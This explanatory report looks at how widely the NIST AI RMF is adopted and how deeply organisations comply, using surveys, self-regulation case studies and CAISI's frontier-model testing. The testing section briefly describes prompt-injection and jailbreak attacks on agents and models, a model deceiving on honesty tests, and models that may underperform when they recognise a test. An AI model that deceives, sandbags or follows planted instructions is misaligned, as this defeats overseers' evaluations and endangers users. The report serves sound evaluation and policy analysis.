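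Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) found that familiarity with frameworks such as the AI RMF was concentrated in large enterprises. Only 14 per cent of small companies were familiar with most of the major standards. Use among small companies is probably lower still, because a company has to know about a framework before it can use it.

The best-documented figure is for influence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, reports that 33 per cent of organisations said the AI RMF influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The share was 36 per cent for ISO/IEC 42001, 43 per cent for the EU's AI Act and 60 per cent for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, while 12 per cent named no influence. The consultancy McKinsey ran the survey with Stanford. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that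 about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. At that sample size, the 33 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the 3-point gap between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too small to rank them. Stanford HAI's appendix does not give the exact wording of the question.

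AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, reports that 49 per cent of surveyed organisations were "aligning with" the AI RMF. The figure probably comes from the survey described in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*, which covered more than 400 risk and audit professionals in the United States, Canada, Germany and Britain. Only 25 per cent of organisations in that survey had fully implemented an AI governance programme of any kind. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 24 per cent of organisations were aligning with the framework but had not fully implemented a programme.

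IAPP (2024) reported that 42 per cent of organisations used the AI RMF to manage AI risk and 25 per cent used no framework. NIST had released version 1.0 only a year earlier, so many of these organisations can't have been using the framework for long.

The European figure is the hardest to interpret. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, polled 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026 and reported the results in *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*. The AI Act was the most cited governance framework, at 45 per cent, and 26 per cent cited "NIST". ISACA's announcement does not specify which NIST document they meant. Some may have meant the Cybersecurity Framework or the Privacy Framework. In a separate ISACA survey on privacy, 45 per cent of respondents used the Privacy Framework.

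| Survey | Who answered | Reported relationship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Flow, 2025 | Small companies | Familiar with most major standards | 14% |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 2025–26 | About 500 organisations in several regions, none in China | Influenced by the AI RMF | 33% |
| AuditBoard, 2025 | Probably the 400 or more risk and audit professionals in four countries | Aligning with the AI RMF | 49% |
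| IAPP, published January 2024 | Mostly privacy professionals | Utilising the AI RMF | 42% |
| ISACA, February 2026 | 681 professionals in Europe | Citing "NIST" | 26% |

The IAPP and Stanford surveys asked different people about different things, so the difference between IAPP's 42 per cent and Stanford's 33 per cent does not mean that organisations abandoned the framework. Stanford and McKinsey first offered the AI RMF as an answer in their latest survey, so their own results cannot yet show a trend.

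None of the surveys measured how many organisations have implemented the AI RMF. Other survey answers suggest the share is well below the headline figures. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38 per cent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, which is one of the first things the Govern function calls for.

Respondents may also overrate their employers. Schellman (2026), a certification company, surveyed 525 professionals at American companies with at least 500 employees. It found that 74 per cent thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 57 per cent said it had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17 per cent thought it could pass without one. Schellman sells such audits and benefits from showing that companies are unprepared, but the inconsistency is in the respondents'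 own answers.

### Who answers the surveys

Professional associations and software vendors tend to survey the people they can reach easily. IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) draws on answers from more than 600 people in 45 countries and territories about how their organisations design and run digital governance programmes. Anyone who can answer such questions probably works at an organisation that already has some digital governance, which many small companies lack.

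Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on an IAPP survey of more than 670 people. Only 8 per cent of them worked at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, although about 98 per cent of American employers are that small. An average across this sample therefore mostly describes large companies. The report's percentages imply that a little under half of the respondents at organisations with fewer than 100 employees said their employer was working on AI governance, compared with more than 90 per cent at organisations with over 80,000.

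Surveys of AI use have the same problem, but they can be compared with an official figure. Stanford's index found that about 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026). That number comes from a different McKinsey survey, in which 38 per cent of the 1,993 participants worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put AI use in 2025 at 20 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees. The two surveys differ in their questions, countries and samples, but a gap this large is a good reason not to apply McKinsey's percentages to companies in general.

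McKinsey weighted the answers to its AI-use survey by each country's share of world GDP. This corrects for differences in response rates between countries, but not for companies with an AI programme answering more often than companies without one in the same country.

### How non-response inflates an adoption rate

People are more likely to complete a questionnaire about something they do. Suppose a country has 10,000 companies, of which 1,000 use the AI RMF, and a researcher surveys them all. Of the users, 30 per cent reply, because the subject interests them and someone there knows the answers, compared with 5 per cent of the non-users.

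| | Companies | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Non-users | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7.5% | 750 |

The researcher finds that 300 of 750 respondents, or 40 per cent, use the framework. The true rate is 10 per cent, even though every respondent told the truth. A larger survey wouldn't correct the error. If the country had 100,000 companies with the same habits, the result would still be 40 per cent, and the smaller margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

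The general rule uses odds, which are the number of users divided by the number of non-users:

odds among respondents = true odds × (reply rate of users ÷ reply rate of non-users)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and users are six times as likely to reply, so the odds among respondents are 6 to 9, which is 40 per cent. The rule also works backwards. If a survey finds a rate of 33 per cent, as Stanford and McKinsey did, the true rate depends on how much more likely users were to reply:

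| Users' likelihood of replying, compared with non-users | True rate behind a result of 33% |
|---|---|
| The same | 33% |
| Twice as high | 20% |
| Three times as high | 14% |
| Six times as high | 8% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for the AI RMF. It could be below one, for example if the most careful companies forbid their staff to answer questionnaires about risk. But the surveys recruit people who work on governance, so overestimation is much more likely.

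### No register and no agreed denominator

There is no count of the organisations that use the AI RMF, or of those that could, so its adoption rate cannot be calculated. Anyone can download the document, and a company does not have to tell NIST when it starts or stops using the framework. Other voluntary schemes avoid at least part of this problem. Canada's government publishes a list of the companies that have signed its voluntary code on generative AI, and accredited certifiers know which companies hold their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

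The choice of denominator can change the result as much as non-response does. In a hypothetical country with 100,000 companies, 20,000 use AI, including 1,000 large ones. If 2,000 companies follow the AI RMF and 400 of them are large, the adoption rate can correctly be given as 2 per cent of all companies, 10 per cent of companies that use AI, or 40 per cent of large companies that use AI. A vendor selling compliance software has a reason to prefer the last figure, and readers may forget the qualification when they repeat it.

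The US government had the same difficulty measuring use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The country has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and banking, each with a federal agency responsible for helping to protect it. In 2018, four years after NIST published the framework, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that none of these agencies was measuring how many organisations in its sector had adopted it. In 2020 most agencies still had no method for doing so, and officials said one reason was that the framework is voluntary. By February 2022, agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors and taken first steps to do so in four, but had taken no steps in the other nine.

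The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 per cent of American organisations used the Cybersecurity Framework in 2015 and projected that half would by 2020. NIST repeated the projection in its publicity. The GAO's findings show that the agencies best placed to check these figures could not have done so, though the findings do not prove Gartner wrong.

Use of the AI RMF is harder to measure. The infrastructure sectors have identifiable members, many of which already report to a regulator. The AI RMF is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, and no federal agency is responsible for counting its users.

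### Two popular figures with no traceable origin

One widely repeated claim is that 40 to 60 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, use the AI RMF. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, attributes the range to "early adoption data" but does not identify the data. The same sentence appears word for word elsewhere, but the copies are not independent evidence. No survey or count behind the figure can be found.

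The claim has also become stronger with repetition. Longterm Wiki says that these companies "reference" the AI RMF in their AI governance strategies, which one line in a policy would satisfy, and that the depth of implementation varies considerably. The range is suspicious too, because it corresponds to 200 to 300 companies, and anyone who had checked all 500 could have given a single number.

The other claim, that 78 per cent of large enterprises "implementing AI solutions" cite the framework, comes from *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an unsigned web page. The page is a weak source because it names no source for the figure and wrongly lists Virginia among the states whose safe harbours refer to the AI RMF. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill containing such a provision in March 2025.

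The 78 per cent may have started as a different statistic. Bloomberg Government reports that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025, ten points more than the year before, which makes the 2024 figure 78 per cent. Somebody could have turned "78 per cent of organisations use AI" into "78 per cent of enterprises using AI cite the AI RMF", though this is only a guess based on the matching numbers. Neither popular figure should be used as evidence of how many organisations have adopted the framework.

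### Filings, policies and government documents

Researchers can read public documents without anyone's cooperation, which avoids the problem of non-response. The annual reports of companies listed in the United States are free to search online. Since late 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required these companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, and many name NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in these disclosures. There is no matching requirement for AI, so a company may follow the AI RMF closely without mentioning it to investors, while another may mention it only as a possible future requirement. No published count seems to separate these cases.

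Some companies' published policies and reports show that they use the framework. Microsoft, for example, arranged its 2024 report on responsible AI around the framework's four functions. Other companies describe their work without mentioning NIST. Fuelle and Sentinella's report includes accounts of AI governance at Mastercard and at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. Neither account names the AI RMF, though TELUS's mentions a privacy certification linked to ISO. Both companies may still use the framework, since a one-page description leaves out a lot.

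The crosswalks by Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and the British and Australian guidance that draws on the AI RMF, show that officials in at least five countries have read it closely, but not how many companies in those countries have. A Japanese company that follows its government's guidelines may meet many of NIST's recommendations and still truthfully answer "no" in a survey about whether it uses the AI RMF.

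### A defensible range

The available figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of professionals at companies that already pay attention to AI governance report some connection with NIST's guidance. The lower figure comes from Europe and may include other NIST documents, and the upper figure comes from a vendor's survey. The range covers everything from citing the framework to using it, so it does not show what share has implemented it.

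The evidence does not support even a range for the share of organisations in general that use the AI RMF, either worldwide or in the United States. It does suggest a rough upper limit for the EU, where the share is almost certainly well below 20 per cent if only a fifth of companies with ten or more employees use AI and companies without AI have little reason to adopt the framework.

There are no separate figures for most of the world. The Stanford and McKinsey survey has no respondents in China, and its published result for the AI RMF is not broken down by region, so it gives no separate figures for Latin America, India or the rest of Asia. Even its regional scores for responsible AI leave out Africa and the Middle East. These are large gaps for a document that might serve as a global standard, particularly the gap for China, whose developers make the best open-weight models.

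Statistics offices could fill some of these gaps fairly cheaply. Eurostat and the US Census Bureau already ask companies whether they use AI, and they draw their samples from business registers, so they know how many companies each answer represents. They do not appear to ask which risk framework a company follows. One extra question about the AI RMF, with "heard of it", "used parts of it" and "worked through all four functions" as separate answers, would produce a better estimate than any existing survey.

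## How deeply organisations comply

Surveys measure how many organisations say they use the AI RMF, but not whether it changes what they do. There is no good evidence yet that the framework makes AI systems safer. The most detailed test so far is a simulation, in which 22 of 120 answers based on the framework would plausibly have reduced risk. Voluntary schemes on industrial pollution have a longer record, and some changed very little.

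### Four levels of compliance

Depth of compliance can be pictured as a ladder with four rungs:

| Rung | Example: the hospital with the triage chatbot | Evidence that would show it | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the framework | Its AI policy says that it follows the AI RMF | The policy, an annual report or a survey answer | Whether anyone at the hospital has read the framework |
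| Producing documents | It writes a risk tolerance, an impact assessment and a test report | The documents, with dates and signatures | Whether managers used them |
| Changing decisions | It delays the launch because the miss rate is above its tolerance | Records of its plans before and after the test | Whether the new decision was safer |
| Lowering risk | The chatbot misses fewer emergencies | Results before and after, compared with hospitals that did not adopt the framework | Harms too rare to appear in the data |

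An organisation that stops at the second rung has decoupled its paperwork from its practice.

The top rung requires a comparison with other hospitals. Suppose hospitals using the framework reduce their miss rate from 6 to 4 per cent in a year, while other hospitals go from 5 to 3 per cent because a new language model recognises heart attacks better. Both groups improved by 2 percentage points, so the framework probably made no difference.

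### A simulated lender

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (July 2026), Joseph Simons and David Broniatowski of George Washington University examine where work under the AI RMF gets stuck. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four employees of a consumer lender: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the "system owner" who manages the AI day to day.

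Each employee dealt with two AI systems. One was a conventional model that gives every loan application a risk score. The other was a "copilot", a language model that assists underwriters, the staff who assess applications. For each system there were three hard cases:

- a borderline rejection with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause and nobody clearly accountable
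- a gradual change in how staff use the system, along with too much reliance on it

This makes 24 combinations, and the model answered each one five times. Every prompt included the AI RMF and asked the employee what to do under it, who had the authority to act and how the action would affect risk. A language model then scored each answer against a fixed rubric.

The rubric distinguishes governance activity, governance value and risk reduction, which correspond roughly to the upper rungs of the ladder. Governance activity means things such as policies, dashboards and reviews. It becomes governance value if it helps the organisation notice a problem, make a decision or correct a mistake. To count as risk reduction, there must also be a concrete way it would make harm less likely or less serious.

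Translating the framework into local tasks was easy. All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the employee's role, turning the AI RMF into work for that role and identifying who was responsible for what. But only 57 achieved governance value, and most of those came from executives:

| Role (30 answers each) | Useful to another level of the organisation | Connected to someone with authority | Governance value |
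|---|---|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Line executive | 23 | 19 | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| System owner | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski do not conclude that executives reason better. Executives can stop a system or pay for a correction, whereas a system owner can often only report a problem. At the hospital, if nurses begin to approve the chatbot's "stay at home" answers without reading them, the person running the chatbot may notice first, but only senior management can give the nurses more time or withdraw the product.

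The type of system mattered more for risk reduction:

| System and case (20 answers each) | Framework fully fits the system | Governance value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weak justification | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model, lending disparity | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model, changing use | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot, weak justification | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot, lending disparity | 8 | 15 | 4 |
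| Copilot, changing use | 16 | 7 | 0 |

The framework "fits" a system if the system's purpose is clear, people still use it as intended, and the organisation can see and correct the sources of risk. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that someone can adjust. The underwriters' copilot also carries risks from how they read its suggestions and write up their decisions. Only answers with both governance value and a full fit reduced risk, and 22 of those 38 answers did so.

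These figures describe the output of language models. Simons and Broniatowski did not observe any real organisations, and they say that the simulation was not meant to predict how people would behave. The 22 answers, 18 per cent of the total, are therefore not an estimate of how many users of the AI RMF lower their risks. The executives' perfect score may also be partly due to the set-up, since a model told that it runs a company can just write that it will act.

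Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who made which decisions. This is only partly convincing, because each simulated system owner wrote a single answer, while a real one can also call a manager, argue, and try again the next week.

The simulation is more useful for diagnosing problems. It suggests that NIST could improve its Playbook by specifying, for each activity, which decision it should inform, who receives the result and who has the authority to act on it. At the hospital, an instruction to monitor the language model would then include the name of someone who can switch the chatbot off.

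### Field studies of practitioners

No published study seems to follow organisations before and after they adopt the AI RMF. The best substitute is research on responsible AI work in general. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, with an average of 27 participants.

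The review found progress on the second rung. In studies from before 2022, developers often discovered bias by accident or after outsiders complained. Since 2023, more developers have described regular in-house procedures for fairness testing, and some now have performance targets that include documentation. Documentation has also become more standard, with staff assigned to it.

Some of this work may still change very little. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and health care in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff the expertise or systematic support to do it. Practitioners also worried that documentation could become a compliance exercise rather than a chance to reconsider a system.

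The review offers little evidence about the top rung. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most relied on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so some of them have a professional interest in how the industry looks, though they report failures as well as progress.

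### Can an organisation comply and still not know whether to deploy?

Saparning (2026) objects in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Organisations using the framework describe risks and plan how to reduce them, but it does not give them permission to operate, as aviation regulators do when they issue airworthiness certificates.

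Saparning proposes to score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. A regulator would set the thresholds, and a system that failed any of them would not get a licence.

Defenders of the AI RMF can reply that NIST built it to organise people's judgement, not to replace it. The acceptable miss rate for a triage chatbot depends on what patients would otherwise do. A rate of 4 per cent might improve care in a town with no nurses on the telephone at night but worsen it in a town with an excellent telephone service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* quotes the parts of the framework that support such a judgement, including a process for matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. *Affirmative safety*, otherwise critical of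 NIST's approach, credits the framework with giving people a common language for discussing risk.

Saparning's scheme also requires judgement, because someone has to choose the thresholds and decide how to turn "effects on third parties" into a number. But, like the EU's AI Act, it takes those decisions away from the company, which matters when most of the harm would fall on other people.

The objection is therefore right about what the framework produces, and the reply is right about its purpose. But the reply depends on the third rung, because a framework that organises judgement is valuable only if the judgement affects what the organisation does. In the simulation, fewer than half of the answers reached that rung.

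### Promises to the White House

AI companies' public promises are easier to check than their internal use of the AI RMF. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangers and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

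| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 53 per cent. Companies did best where the promised action also helped them sell their products, such as reporting what their models could do, which all 16 did. They did much worse on security for model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its individual scores fit the lower figure.) The indicator closest to the ladder's third rung is whether a company has empowered its trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had.

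A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the companies never promised to publish evidence except under the commitment on public reporting, and some have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A high score can also overstate compliance. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes sexual exploitation of children harder to detect. Companies also scored well on labelling AI-generated audio and images partly because several of them made no models that produce either.

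The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the commitments asked for. A company can comply fully without reducing any risk if it commits only to what it already does.

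### Safety frameworks under commercial pressure

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more demanding promises. Twenty of them eventually agreed to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework. Without one, no one can check whether those companies are keeping the rest of the commitment.

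Companies that did publish a framework have sometimes departed from it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases collected by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 72 per cent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. The company may have made that model more honest, or only better at the test.

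In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But when a company both sets and measures its own thresholds, stricter consequences for crossing them make it more tempting to find that a model falls below them.

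The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its panel graded companies against its own standards rather than against what each company had promised. The weakened pledges are better evidence of whether companies keep their promises, since anyone can compare two versions of a published policy.

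### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, but researchers have studied the chemical industry's voluntary programme for much longer. The American industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at Bhopal in India and a steep fall in public trust. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices but, like organisations using the AI RMF, set their own targets. For example, the association asked them to reduce waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

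In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme with the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that factories emit. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

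Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, they did not improve faster than others, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. In the company-level comparison before and after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. The evidence that membership slowed progress is weaker than the evidence against a benefit, because the slowing effect was no longer statistically significant in the model that best controls for lasting differences between companies. Later research, which covered a longer period and corrected for differences in who chose to join, estimated that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

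The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half during the years King and Lenox studied, so a member could have reported impressive progress and credited Responsible Care. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still presents members' results this way, including a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Such results show the programme's effect only when compared with those of similar companies outside it.

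King and Lenox suggest two reasons for the failure. Poor performers could join to improve their image, and outsiders could not easily tell which members were complying. Both reasons apply to the AI RMF, which any company can say it uses.

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certified by an outside body. If the lack of independent checks was the main problem, this should have helped. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. They share two researchers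 and could have missed a small benefit, but they are a reason not to assume that an audit is a remedy in itself.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a better record. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it combines outside certification with targets the organisation sets itself. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after statistical controls. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also by Potoski and Prakash, found that certification improved compliance with government regulations among about 3,700 facilities.

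Other research on ISO 14001 has found mixed results, partly because of decoupling. Certified facilities differ in how thoroughly they put the standard into practice, and how well they do so affects their environmental performance. A factory that has redesigned its production can hold the same certificate as one that has mainly improved its record-keeping.

Pressure from buyers may widen the difference between formal compliance and actual practice. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001. A supplier that might lose its largest customer has a strong reason to get the certificate, but no extra reason to cut emissions unless the customer also asks about them. The Pentagon's suppliers were in a similar position when they promised to follow NIST's security requirements and nobody checked.

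### Conditions for success

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

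| Scheme | Who checks | Consequence of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The company itself | Offers of help; no expulsions | Members improved no faster than others |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Pressure to obtain certification | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate | Larger emission cuts in a major study, uneven results elsewhere |
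| Nuclear power institute | Expert inspectors from the industry | The regulator can close the plant | Fewer risks, according to Rees |
| White House commitments | Nobody | None | About half of the indicators met; effect on behaviour unknown |
| AI RMF | The organisation itself | None, unless a law or contract adds one | Unknown |

Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks. The schemes in the table broadly fit this argument, but there are too few of them to tell which condition matters most. The nuclear industry also had few companies and little price competition, so its operators had less to lose from being careful. AI developers compete fiercely, so Responsible Care is the closer comparison.

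Outside audits seem to help only if the auditor examines something that affects the harm and the company loses more by failing than by complying. If a hospital uses a vendor's chatbot, for example, an audit of the hospital's paperwork would meet neither condition, while testing the chatbot on messages the vendor has never seen, and making the contract depend on the result, would meet both.

Someone also has to be able to measure the result. King and Lenox call for "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it. They could study Responsible Care because American law made factories report their emissions, and they doubted that such research would be possible in many other industries. There is no comparable public record of the harm AI systems cause, broken down by company and by whether the company follows the AI RMF. Until there is one, it will be hard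 to tell whether a framework works.

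## Voluntary US testing of frontier models

King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders to check what an industry reports about itself. Since 2024, the US government has had a small team of such outsiders at NIST. The team tests frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees, and it cannot block a release. Its tests have found flaws, including some that OpenAI fixed within one business day. In 2026, the team stopped publishing its results, and the White House gave the NSA a separate set of classified tests to run.

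### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after an executive order on AI. In February 2024 more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined the institute's consortium to help NIST write guidelines and design tests. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

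President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The consortium also dropped "safety" from its name and became the NIST AI Consortium. Wired had reported in March that NIST no longer listed AI safety and AI fairness among the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to work on reducing ideological bias.

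The testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover evaluations before release and some joint research, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

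The centre became CAISSI in the autumn, when the White House replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

### How the centre tests a model

The American institute published its late 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in some detail. OpenAI gave the institute and its British counterpart access to the model for a limited period before release. The testers examined its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They gave older models the same tasks to see what o1 added to the abilities already available.

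The American testers measured hacking ability with 40 challenges from public competitions. In a typical challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, or 45 per cent, and the best older model solved 14. Three of the challenges, all on cryptography, had not been solved by any older model. In another set of tasks, o1 had to improve a machine-learning model. On a scale where 100 per cent was the best improvement by humans, o1 averaged 48 per cent and the best older model averaged 49.

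These figures are more informative than a company's statement that it follows the AI RMF, but they are imprecise. With only 40 challenges, the 95 per cent confidence interval around o1's hacking score runs from about 31 to 60 per cent. The institutes called their findings preliminary. A low score would also be weaker evidence than a high one, since testers with more time or better tools might have obtained a higher score, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

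OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024, but the public did not see them until 18 December, so the first customers chose the model without them. The report compared o1 with other models but included no threshold for release, such as a maximum number of hacking challenges a model could solve.

A developer has no legal duty to act on the results, but it may still want to, particularly if the flaw is easy to fix and would embarrass it later. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for using a computer on a user's behalf. By OpenAI's account, the testers found two new security vulnerabilities and combined them with a known way of misleading AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let a criminal take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one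 business day.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. When the two institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) worked in most of the American testers' attempts. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published the finding four weeks later. Other companies' models had the same problem, so a developer that held its model back would have lost customers to competitors with similar safeguards.

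The centre can test a model without the developer's agreement if the model's weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Other researchers can download the DeepSeek models and test them for the same weaknesses. But Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, and foreign readers may reasonably want a second opinion from an institute whose government doesn't promote competing products.

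### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST has also drafted advice on what developers should do before and after such tests. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, first released in July 2024, deals with large general-purpose models that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It has seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how people could misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
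3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before release.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Tell the public enough about the risk.

The order of the objectives matters because some precautions are useful only if taken early. A developer should estimate a model's dangerous abilities before training it, for example from what similar, smaller models can do. If the developer discovers only after training that the model is good at hacking, thieves may already have a reason to steal it.

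The second draft, released in January 2025, added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. It also gave more attention to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. This matters to developers who publish their models' weights. A model adds little risk by explaining how to grow a dangerous microbe if a textbook explains it equally well, but it adds a lot if it can spot the mistake that keeps ruining an amateur's experiment.

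The draft addresses the dangers of frontier models much more directly than the AI RMF does, but developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST appears not to have published a final version. A foreign regulator could use the seven objectives as questions for developers, but would have to set its own limits on risk.

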